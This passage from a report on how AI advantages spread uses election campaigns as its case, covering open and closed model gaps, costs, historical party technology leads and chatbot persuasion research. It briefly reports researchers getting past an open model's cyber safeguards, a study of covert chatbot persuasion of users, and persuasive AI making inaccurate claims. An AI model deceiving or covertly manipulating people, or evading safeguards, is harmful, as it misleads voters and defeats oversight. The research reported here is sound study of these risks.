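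The gap may also be larger on long tasks. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

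Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. It also says either kind is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Most of the letters and leaflets in Rivera's campaign would take a person far less time than that, so Cole could use an open model for them and lose little.

Scores also don't measure how reliably a model works outside the test. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. He also expects closed laboratories to gain from training their models directly on users' feedback. If he is right, a popular closed model's lead could compound.

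### How long the restriction on Mythos held

The clearest case of a restricted capability reaching rivals is the ability to build a complete cyberattack without human help. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A month later, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open models had already made the question of who should have Mythos moot.

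Uren was a little early. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for cybersecurity at the time, was similar to a closed model from February and well short of the strongest American ones. By late September, about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model had strong capabilities of the same kind. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. That five-month gap is the time from one model's announcement to a report on another with a similar ability, not the time between equal scores, so it doesn't contradict Barry's longer lag.

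Followers can stay this close partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, just as imitators of earlier products avoided some of the pioneer's costs. A laboratory can slow distillation by keeping its model private or checking who its customers are, because rivals need access to the model's outputs. Selling to everybody earns the laboratory more but gives rivals more to learn from.

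### From release to an affordable price

The price of the newest models is a poor measure of how fast a given ability becomes cheaper, because each new model can do more. Anthropic cut the price of output from $50 to $40 per million tokens when it replaced Fable 5.1 with the more capable Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Measuring the fall in price for a fixed ability requires comparing what it costs to do the same work with different models.

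AISI did this for cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model with similar results | Cost per task | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months |

The price fell by 60% in one case and 98% in the other. Two pairs are too few to establish a yearly rate, and tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones. Still, even a 60% fall is large for four months. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year of their release, so a user who can wait that long may not need to rent a model.

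Even the best model is cheap enough for routine writing that its price is unlikely to stop a serious campaign from using it. At Fable 5.2's price, the output for 100,000 letters of 500 words each costs about $2,700. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. At one-fiftieth of the price, the same output would cost about $54.

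Long tasks cost more because the model works through far more text. Each of AISI's simulated network attacks could use 100 million tokens, costing about $85 with Opus 4.6 or $46 with GLM-5.2. A thousand tasks of that size would cost $85,000 or $46,000. Anthropic also charges double for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If Rivera pays for it and Cole doesn't, she can get a long analysis back sooner when both need to respond to the same news, even though they use the same model.

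### How access to AI agents can differ

Price matters most when people use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe how access to agents can be unequal in availability, quality and quantity.

Availability combines access with part of uptake, since it depends on whether someone can obtain an agent, afford it and operate it. Sharp and colleagues stress that a working agent requires not only access to a model but also software to connect it to other systems and people who can set it up. Downloading an open model removes the developer's control, but the user needs computing power and engineers, which favours those with more money. Renting avoids that burden but leaves the user dependent on the provider's terms.

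An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, behaviour and ability to use outside tools and data. Two agents can match on some of these and differ on others. Cole may rent the same model as Rivera and still have a worse agent if hers can search a well-kept voter file and his can't. Companies that control databases and software platforms can therefore affect who benefits. So can governments, which might one day allow only weaker versions of agents to be exported.

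Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. If Rivera can pay for 50 agents and Cole for one, her agents can research 50 districts in the time his takes to research one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperformed a single more advanced one, but also studies in which the gains fell sharply because the agents were too alike. Extra spending therefore helps most when a task divides into many different parts.

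The paper argues that agents differ from earlier technologies because they let one person direct something like a workforce and may negotiate or bid directly against other people's agents. It offers a framework and does not measure how unequal access is. It also describes how agents could narrow gaps, for instance by filling in official forms for people who would otherwise need paid help. It calls for data on who uses agents, by income and place, and on how far free agents lag behind paid ones.

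### From availability to skilled use

Even users with identical agents may get different results. Sharp and colleagues point to differences in how well people fit agents into their work, check the agents' output and know the subject. They expect technical skill to matter less as interfaces improve, and note that ChatGPT, which people use in ordinary language, has spread rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. But even with an easier interface, a campaign manager still needs to know which tasks to delegate and when to distrust the answer.

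Learning to use AI well is probably the slowest stage. Open models match closed ones within about three to ten months, depending on the test, and the cost of some tasks has fallen by more than half in four months. There is no comparable measurement for skilled use. The best evidence is that people who already have access still differ widely. For example, OpenAI found a sevenfold gap in reasoning use between heavy and median users of the same plan. That gap was measured at one point in time, so it doesn't show how long the lighter users will take to catch up. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, which suggests a long wait, although AI has spread faster so far.

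Most competitors also don't have to wait for an open model. Cole can rent Fable 5.2 the same day Rivera does. If he insists on an open model, he waits about three months. If his staff then need a year to learn to use it well, the wait for the model is only a fifth of his total delay.

The order could change if laboratories kept their strongest models private for a year or more. The laboratories and anyone they shared the models with would then have the advantage, and their rivals would not be able to close the gap through training.

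## Did earlier technology leads in election campaigns last?

American parties have overtaken one another in campaign technology several times since the 1960s, so their history gives some idea of how long rivals take to learn a new tool. The leads whose length is known lasted eight years or more, although several of the dates are matters of judgement. Some political scientists had expected shorter leads. *Prototype Politics* (Kreiss, 2016) quotes Bruce Bimber, who argued that presidential campaigns usually match each other's innovations soon, as they had with radio, television and direct mail.

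| Lead | Party ahead | Began | Other party caught up | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising by direct mail | Republican | Mid-1960s, large by the 1970s | 2004 | About 30 years |
| National voter database | Republican | 1990 | 2006 to 2008 | 16 to 18 years |
| Online organising and data analysis | Democratic | 2008 | 2016 | About 8 years |
| Mass testing of online adverts | Republican | 2016 | No clear date | Unknown |
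| Online fundraising platform | Democratic | 2004 (ActBlue) | Software in 2019 (WinRed); donors not by 2026 | 15 years for software, at least 22 for donors |

### Republican leads in mail and voter data

After Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election, the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie copied the names and addresses of about 12,500 Goldwater donors at the Library of Congress. He used the list to start mailing appeals, according to NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004*. Conservatism was then a marginal movement that relied on membership fees and a few wealthy donors. Moriyama explains that direct mail let the movement collect small sums from many people. Millions of small donors eventually gave to the Republican Party this way.

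In 2004 Viguerie said that the Democrats had "basically" erased the advantage. It had lasted a long time for a technique that needs only a printer, stamps and a list. However, Bimber was writing about presidential campaigns, while Viguerie was writing about fundraising across the conservative movement, where the gap may have lasted longer. Viguerie also had a reason to exaggerate how far his own side had slipped, because he was scolding it for careless targeting.

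The Republicans began work on a national voter database in 1990. By 2004 the Democrats seemed to have caught up. CBS News reported that the Republican database, Voter Vault, had 165 million names and the Democrats' database, DataMart, had 158 million records. Barbagallo, writing in NonProfit PRO, thought the Democrats had caught up as early as 2002.

The Republicans' database was only 4% larger than the Democrats', but this understated their lead because the Democrats' data was of lower quality. Ben Self, the Democratic National Committee's director of technology, later said in Computerwoche's *Parties look to IT for election edge* that the party's list of Colorado voters had more names than the state had people, and that some Florida voters appeared to live in a city called "Fort" in the state of "Lauderdale". Jaquith (2006), in *The Demzilla Downfall?*, adds that the software, known as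 Demzilla, was so slow that the party had in effect abandoned it by late 2005.

The Democrats then caught up quickly. The national committee spent $8 million on rebuilding its database, and a group of Democrats under Harold Ickes, a former White House official, built a separate one called Catalist. According to Computerwoche, campaigners used Catalist's data in 12 states to reach around 60 million voters in the 2006 midterms. The Democrats had their new databases working two years after the defeat that exposed the Republicans' lead, which had taken more than a decade to build.

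### The Democratic lead of 2008 and 2012

Barack Obama's 2008 campaign ran a website where supporters could form groups, raise money, organise local events and look up voters in their neighbourhood. His 2012 campaign added a large analytics team, which used statistical models to decide whom to contact and what to say. The Republican strategist Karl Rove described the difference between the parties in *Closing the GOP's Election Data Deficit* (Rove, 2013). Republicans modelled the electorate once, in late spring or early summer, and hoped the model would stay accurate until November. Obama's staff surveyed voters continually and kept updating their models. They also added volunteers, donors and website visitors to the voter file to match volunteers with voters they already knew.

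Kreiss measured the gap by counting the people who worked on technology, digital media, data and analytics in each presidential campaign.

| General election | Democratic staff | Republican staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 34 (Kerry) | 6 (Bush) |
| 2008 | 131 (Obama) | 15 (McCain) |
| 2012 | 342 (Obama) | 87 (Romney) |

This measure has limits. In 2004, John Kerry had nearly six times as many such staff as George W. Bush, yet people in both parties agree that Bush had the better data and field operation. Kreiss's count covers campaign staff, so it may miss work that party committees and consultants did for Bush.

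After Mitt Romney lost the 2012 presidential election, the Republican National Committee concluded in a published review that the Democrats had a clear lead in digital media and in contacting voters. Karl Rove reported in March 2013 that Republicans from Silicon Valley were already modernising the party's voter file for the 2014 midterms.

By 2016 the Republicans had caught up without copying Obama. MIT Technology Review's *US election campaign technology from 2008 to 2018, and beyond* (2018) describes how Hillary Clinton's engineers built dozens of tools, while Donald Trump's small team bought commercial ones. Trump's digital director said the campaign used the Republican Party's data. Facebook, Google and Twitter also sent employees to work in Trump's offices and teach his staff to use their advertising systems. Clinton's campaign turned down the same offer. According to an internal Facebook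 paper, Trump's campaign tested 5.9 million different adverts between June and November, and Clinton's tested 66,000. These numbers measure activity rather than votes, but they suggest that a new technology let the follower skip much of what the leader had built.

### Why parties with the same technology differed

The differences between the parties were larger and lasted longer than one would expect, given that both could buy the same computers and recruit from the same industries. Kreiss explains this by treating each party as a network that includes its campaigns, committees, consultants and allied groups. A campaign can use only the tools and trained people that its network has built up over earlier elections.

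People from outside politics tend to bring new ideas into this network. Carol Davidsen, for instance, worked in telecommunications and cable television before joining Obama's 2012 campaign. She devised the Optimizer, which matched the voters the campaign wanted to reach with the programmes they watched, so that the campaign could buy cheaper advertising slots. Obama's 2012 campaign hired 48 people whose main experience was in technology or data analysis, while Romney's hired seven. Kreiss argues that outsiders also need experienced campaigners around them. Eleven people who had worked together on Obama's 2008 campaign moved to the party or its organising arm for the 2010 midterms, and then to the 2012 campaign, where they worked alongside the newcomers.

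After an election, some campaign staff start companies that take their methods to other campaigns. Between 2004 and May 2014, former Democratic campaign technologists founded 67 firms and other organisations, and their Republican counterparts founded 15. More than a third of Obama's 54 analytics staff joined one of these firms, Civis Analytics. Bryan Whitaker, a former technology director at the Democratic National Committee, told Kreiss that a firm can sell a tool to smaller campaigns and spend the income on improving it, which the committee could not do, as he understood the rules.

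These networks also keep know-how inside the party. Businesses learn a good deal by hiring their rivals' staff, but only one of the 629 campaign technologists whom Kreiss traced had worked for both parties, and most political consultants also serve only one side. A party can rarely hire its opponent's experts, so it has to train its own or find them outside politics. Suppliers without a party allegiance, such as Facebook in 2016, spread skills between parties faster because they will teach either side, and most AI companies are suppliers of this kind.

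### Does losing speed up adoption?

Each party made its biggest investments in technology after a disappointing election. Kreiss argues that a defeat changes a party's direction when its members believe they should have won, and that they then look for a campaign to imitate, which he calls a prototype. Howard Dean lost the 2004 Democratic primaries, but his campaign attracted a group of young programmers. After John Kerry lost the general election, Democrats adopted Dean's campaign as their prototype. Thirteen former staff of Dean and another losing candidate, Wesley Clark, started 18 firms and organisations.

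Culture Digitally's *Political Prototypes* quotes a senior member of Romney's analytics staff, who recalled "a sense of complacency" on the right after Bush's 2004 victory. John McCain's defeat in 2008 didn't end it, because Republicans could blame the economic crisis and an unpopular president, and few of them thought better technology would have helped. A group of digital consultants began a campaign called Rebuild the Party but gave up in early 2010. The party changed course only after losing the 2012 election, which many members had expected to win.

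Losing an election doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make a party invest heavily. This conclusion rests on very few elections, and the reasoning may be circular, since a party that invests heavily after a defeat will naturally say it should have won. Kreiss also cites the political scientist Daniel Galvin, who found that presidents build up their party when they think it is weak. On that view, a party must believe it is behind before it invests, whether or not it has just lost.

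Parties act on their beliefs about why they lost, even if those beliefs are wrong. The Republicans rebuilt their data operation after 2012 because they thought Obama's had beaten them. That explanation is much less certain than their review suggested.

### Did the 2012 lead decide the election?

Rove doubted that Obama's data advantage had made much difference. Obama received 94% as many votes in 2012 as in 2008, while Romney, with supposedly inferior data, received 102% as many as McCain had in 2008. This comparison is weak evidence, because enthusiasm for Obama had been unusually high in 2008 and his vote might have fallen further without his data team.

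Rove also considered what would follow if better data had added two percentage points to Obama's vote. That would have won him Florida, Ohio and Virginia, which together had 60 electoral votes. But Obama won 332, so even on this generous assumption he would have won without the data lead, with 272 electoral votes, two more than he needed.

Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data* asked Obama's staff how much of his four-point margin in the popular vote was due to his campaign. Several said they didn't know. Elan Kriegel, who ran analytics for the battleground states, credited the campaign as a whole with two points "at most". Dan Porter, the director of statistical modelling, pointed out that the fair comparison is with an ordinary well-funded campaign, not with no campaign at all. The share due to superior analytics would then be smaller still.

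Campaigning itself can have a large effect on turnout. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) compared people who lived in the same television market but on different sides of a state border. Viewers in the Denver market, for example, see the same adverts and news whether they live in Colorado, where both presidential campaigns worked hard in 2012, or in Wyoming, which both ignored. Any difference in turnout should therefore come mainly from door-knocking, phone calls and post. Enos and Fowler estimate that the two campaigns together raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in the most heavily targeted states and led about 2.6 million additional people to vote nationwide.

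The effect is plausible because the campaigns contacted people so often. In Nevada, Romney's campaign alone attempted about five phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and half a door knock for every eligible voter. Earlier experiments suggest that a call raises turnout by 0.4 percentage points on average, a piece of mail by 0.7 and a visit by 1.0. If these effects add up, Romney's efforts would have raised turnout by about three points (5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0). An equal effort by Obama would bring the total to six, not far below the estimate.

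The parties' turnout efforts mostly cancelled each other out. *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) estimated the effects on likely Democrats and likely Republicans separately. Turnout rose by similar amounts among each party's strongest supporters, and the study found no evidence that Obama's campaign was better at raising it, despite its more advanced technology. Each campaign still needed its ground operation to offset the other's.

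Other researchers disagree with Enos and Fowler about the details. Aaron Strauss used similar data but made voters comparable in a different way. He found much smaller effects on turnout and a noticeable difference in Obama's favour. John Sides and Lynn Vavreck looked at where the campaigns had field offices and found a small advantage for Obama that did not decide the election. Enos and Fowler had to guess voters' party from their demographics, so their method could miss a difference of about a point, which is enough to decide a very close state.

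### Could better data have changed minds?

Obama's technology lead might have mattered more for persuasion than for turnout. In February 2012 his campaign made about 300,000 phone calls to a random sample of voters and polled around 20,000 people two days later. Those in the group it had called were about four percentage points more likely to support him.

Later research suggests that this effect would have faded by November. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on how people vote in a general election is zero. Contact often seemed to work when it came months before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, as Obama's campaign did. The effect then wore off, and the same methods usually stopped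 working near election day. Opposing campaigns can't simply have cancelled out the effect in these experiments, because they had no way of knowing which voters the researchers had chosen to contact.

One exception favours campaigns with good data. Working America, a group that sends canvassers door to door, ran large experiments early in the election cycle to find which kinds of voters could be persuaded. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). At that rate, a campaign would need about 180,000 conversations to gain 10,000 votes. The method works only in some elections and takes much money and skill. A campaign with better technology could therefore win a close race by choosing better which voters to contact, but the average campaign gains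 far less.

The research on persuasion doesn't cover a candidate's positions or overall message. Campaign contact does change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

Obama's 2012 campaign used Facebook for relational organising, which means asking supporters to contact people they already know. The programme was one of the most praised inventions of that year, but nobody knows whether it worked because the campaign never ran an experiment on it. More than 600,000 supporters made over five million contacts with friends whom the campaign wanted to reach. Pacific Standard applied the results of a 2010 Facebook study to those contacts and estimated about 20,000 extra voters, compared with a national margin of five million. Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, said she had no idea whether the true number was 100 or 100,000.

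Lilleker, in a review also titled *Prototype Politics*, doubts that technology was pivotal in any of these contests. He notes that the Democrats still had the better technology in 2014 but lost ground.

### Failures and short leads disappear from the record

People study the technology of winning campaigns much more than the technology of losing ones. In 2012, Romney's campaign built a system called Orca to direct its volunteers on election day, but it had severe technical problems that day. Orca became a cautionary tale among specialists, but few people now remember the Democrats' Demzilla database, or a 2008 experiment in Wisconsin in which voters became less likely to support the candidate after his campaign contacted them. If Obama had narrowly lost in 2012, his untested Facebook programme might have the same reputation as Orca.

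As with market pioneers, a record that omits failures makes early adoption look safer than it was, and probably makes leads look longer too. Kreiss notes that campaigns constantly copy each other's tools during an election, and hardly anyone records an advantage that lasted three weeks. The durations in the table above are for leads large enough for people to notice.

Bush's 2004 operation was the most advanced of its time and he won, but Dean's losing campaign gets most of the credit for that year's innovations. One Republican consultant thought his side should have done more to publicise its work.

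### Why the fundraising lead lasted

ActBlue, an online platform that collects donations for Democratic candidates and causes, opened in 2004. Republicans had no equivalent until WinRed opened in 2019. Before then, Democrats in 73 of the most competitive House races had raised more than $62 million from people who gave $200 or less, while Republicans had raised barely $27 million, according to WFDD's *Democrats Built A Small-Donor Money Machine. Now, Republicans Want Their Own*.

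This gap did not narrow after 2019, as would be expected if better software had been its main cause. Political Wire's *The GOP's Big Small Donor Problem* (2026) reports that the number of WinRed donors fell from 2.2 million in the 2022 election cycle to about 1.5 million in 2026. James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, had about as many donors as all Republican candidates and committees combined. ActBlue's *The Surge Before the Blue Wave* (2026) reports more than three million donors in 123 days. Republicans received less than a fifth of small donations to congressional campaigns in 2026, according to Raw Story's *'Just apocalyptic'* (2026). That is a Democratic lead of more than four to one, compared with 2.3 to one in the earlier House races, although the two figures cover different contests.

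The two leads that lasted longest, direct mail and ActBlue, were both in fundraising. A list of donors keeps much of its value from one election to the next, and the money it brings in can pay for finding more donors. Analytics findings go out of date faster. Kriegel found that the voters who seemed open to persuasion in March 2012 were not the same people who seemed open to it in September. Some improvements to Obama's emails stopped working within months. His staff preferred short emails, but Elizabeth Warren's Senate campaign raised more with long ones.

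A shared platform also benefits from its size. Obama's 2012 website stored donors' card details so they could give again with one click, which Rove says raised dramatically more money. A platform that serves many candidates can offer one-click giving for all of them. More than 20,000 campaigns and causes used ActBlue in the third quarter of 2026. New donors make the platform more useful to campaigns, and donors have more reason to return as campaigns join. ActBlue now also sells websites, canvassing tools and contact databases, which makes it harder for a campaign to leave.

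WinRed can offer the same convenience, though, so these mechanisms don't fully explain why its donors left. Republican strategists blame years of panicky appeals for money, according to Raw Story's *GOP insider admits they 'beat the absolute hell' out of donors* (2026). Small donors kept giving to Trump, however, after the party's defeat in the midterms, according to Political Wire's *Grassroots Supporters Are Refilling Trump's War Chest* (2026), so Republican small donors clearly exist. Many Democrats probably gave in 2026 because they opposed the president. ActBlue's head start may have built the habit of giving online, but nobody has separated its effect from these political causes.

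Republicans did not match the platform's small donors, but they countered the Democrats' lead with money from other sources. The Republican National Committee raised $172 million in 2025, while the Democratic National Committee raised nearly $146 million, according to CBS News (2026). In the first 18 days of September 2026, advertisers who supported Republicans in ten key Senate races outspent those who supported Democrats by $83 million, according to Goddard's *Republicans Are Unleashing Their Fundraising Advantage* (2026). But Democratic congressional candidates raised $2.1 billion over the whole cycle and Republican candidates raised $1.3 billion, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Money from the candidates' own donors allowed Democrats to stay competitive in key races, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Dominate Fundraising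 in Q3* (2026).

A party in power can also investigate a platform that helps its opponents. In June 2026, ActBlue's chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, appeared before a Republican-led congressional committee and used her constitutional right not to answer questions. ActBlue calls the investigations partisan. Its *While Republicans Cry Foul, Their Own Fundraising Platform Has Real Answers* (2026) argues that the Republican platform, WinRed, is the one that should be questioned. The investigations had no visible effect on donations that year. From July to September, donors gave $833 million through ActBlue, its highest total for any quarter outside a presidential election year.

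## How much can AI change what voters think?

Ordinary campaign contact has little or no effect on how people vote in general elections. In paid experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot has moved opinions much further. *Nature* published a well-known example in December 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about six minutes.

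The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points. These figures are changes in an average rating, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 5 to 9 on the scale still prefers Trump.

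Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidate's personality, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). All participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

A companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared what makes chatbots persuasive. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Of eight strategies, giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would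 move opinions by an estimated 16 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign without AI can still hire skilled people to persuade voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated the policy again. The table gives each group's effect on that rating, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

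| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
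| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance.

AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

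These results suggest that a campaign can't catch up in text conversations only by training its volunteers. But it can rent a system that writes just as fast. The experiments may overstate AI's lead, because nobody in them could copy and paste, while campaign volunteers who text voters can send prepared answers and may know the voters personally.

The fourth experiment measured action by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

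Persuading people to act seems to differ from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of British adults who signed a real petition by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents. However, the study did not test turnout, and voting takes much more effort than signing a petition.

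### Why an election would move less than a survey

A campaign has to find voters who will talk to a chatbot, whereas paid study participants have already agreed to. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people with adverts on Meta's platforms offering $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages.

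Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by online video advert. This assumes that the chatbot works as well on the public as it did in their survey, but that the adverts have only 1% of their survey effect. Chen and colleagues chose 1% to be cautious, and the median guess of 12 experts was 14%. At 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The ranking therefore depends on how much each method's effect shrinks outside a survey, which nobody has measured for chatbots.

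People also rarely give their own chatbot a chance to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service that 3,160 American voters used for 12 weeks. During the last eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the single conversation would have moved support by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion by about one point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero.

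Four in ten people in the covert group never received an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The rest usually got a brief mention, which persuaded them far less than the open conversation persuaded others. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A campaign has even less control over the chatbots people already use, so it has to start conversations itself. In 2026 some campaigns were trying this with AI-written text messages, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

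The effects of a conversation also fade, although at different rates in different experiments.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Immigration policy (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Candidates, the *Nature* study (Vargiu and Nai) | 1 month | About 33% |
| British policies, the *Science* study (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
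| British policies, AI against experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, 2,782 participants rated their issues again in September 2026. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first. A campaign could hold its conversations closer to election day, but other kinds of campaign contact usually stop working then.

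Opponents can also respond, even without AI of their own. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Cole could weaken Rivera's chatbot in the same way by telling his supporters not to trust it.

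### An illustration: from conversations to votes

Suppose that Rivera's district has 300,000 voters and that, a month before the election, all of them see an advert inviting them to talk to her chatbot. The calculation below is only an illustration. The response rate comes from the Meta test, and the size and persistence of the effect come from the *Nature* study. For simplicity, suppose also that each point on the preference scale equals one changed vote per 100 conversations, and that everyone who responds initially supports Cole.

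| Step | Assumption | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| See the invitation | Everyone | 300,000 |
| Hold a conversation | 73 in 8,253 | 2,650 |
| Switch to Rivera at once | 3.9 in 100 | 103 |
| Still support her on election day | One in three | 34 |

Each switch takes a vote from Cole and gives one to Rivera, so 34 switches change the margin by 68 votes, or about 0.02% of the total. At the cost per conversation in the Meta test, the programme would cost nearly $10,000, or about $280 per switched vote.

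The response rate matters most. If all 300,000 voters talked to the chatbot, 3,900 would switch and the margin would change by 7,800 votes, enough to decide many close races. Even a perfect chatbot would switch fewer votes at the current response rate, because it could persuade only the 2,650 people who talk to it. A campaign with a large list of voters who answer its messages could therefore gain more from an average model than a campaign without such a list could from the best one.

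If Cole runs the same programme with equal success, as many voters switch to him as to Rivera, and neither gains. If Rivera's chatbot is 50% more persuasive than his, she has a net gain of about 17 voters.

### Cheaper emails and adverts

AI can help a campaign by saving staff time, even if it doesn't make the campaign more persuasive. Tech for Campaigns, which works for Democrats, ran an early test in Virginia in 2023. It sent an email for 16 campaigns in two versions, one that staff wrote alone and one that they wrote with Google's Bard. It then repeated the test with ChatGPT, using 25 emails for four state House campaigns. People checked and edited every email. The AI-assisted emails raised 3.5 times as much money per hour of work in the first round and 4.4 times as much in the second, according to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024).

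Money raised per hour of writing depends on both how much donors give and how long the emails take to write. If donors give the same amount and staff need a quarter of the time, it quadruples. The test is therefore good evidence that AI saved labour, but not that it wrote more convincing appeals. The savings also can't exceed the time staff previously spent writing emails.

In August 2024, Higher Ground Labs, which funds political technology for Democrats and progressives, tested short videos and images about abortion that it had asked agencies to make with four different levels of AI use. It showed them to 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. Its report, *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), found that AI-assisted adverts could match those made without it, but not consistently, and AI did not always save time or money. Teams with more AI expertise did better, but the test covered only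 15 pieces of content, so one or two unusually good agencies could account for that pattern. Still, the result fits the difference between access and uptake, since every agency could have bought the same tools.

Both tests used models that are far out of date. Writing with AI has since become cheaper for both early and late adopters.

### How much does the better model matter?

One side could keep a lead in persuasion only if its rivals couldn't match its system. Early research suggested that larger models offered little advantage. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested single messages from 24 models on 25,982 people and found that the best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

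A model's size matters more in conversation, but less than its later training. In the *Science* study, a model initially trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two same-sized versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points.

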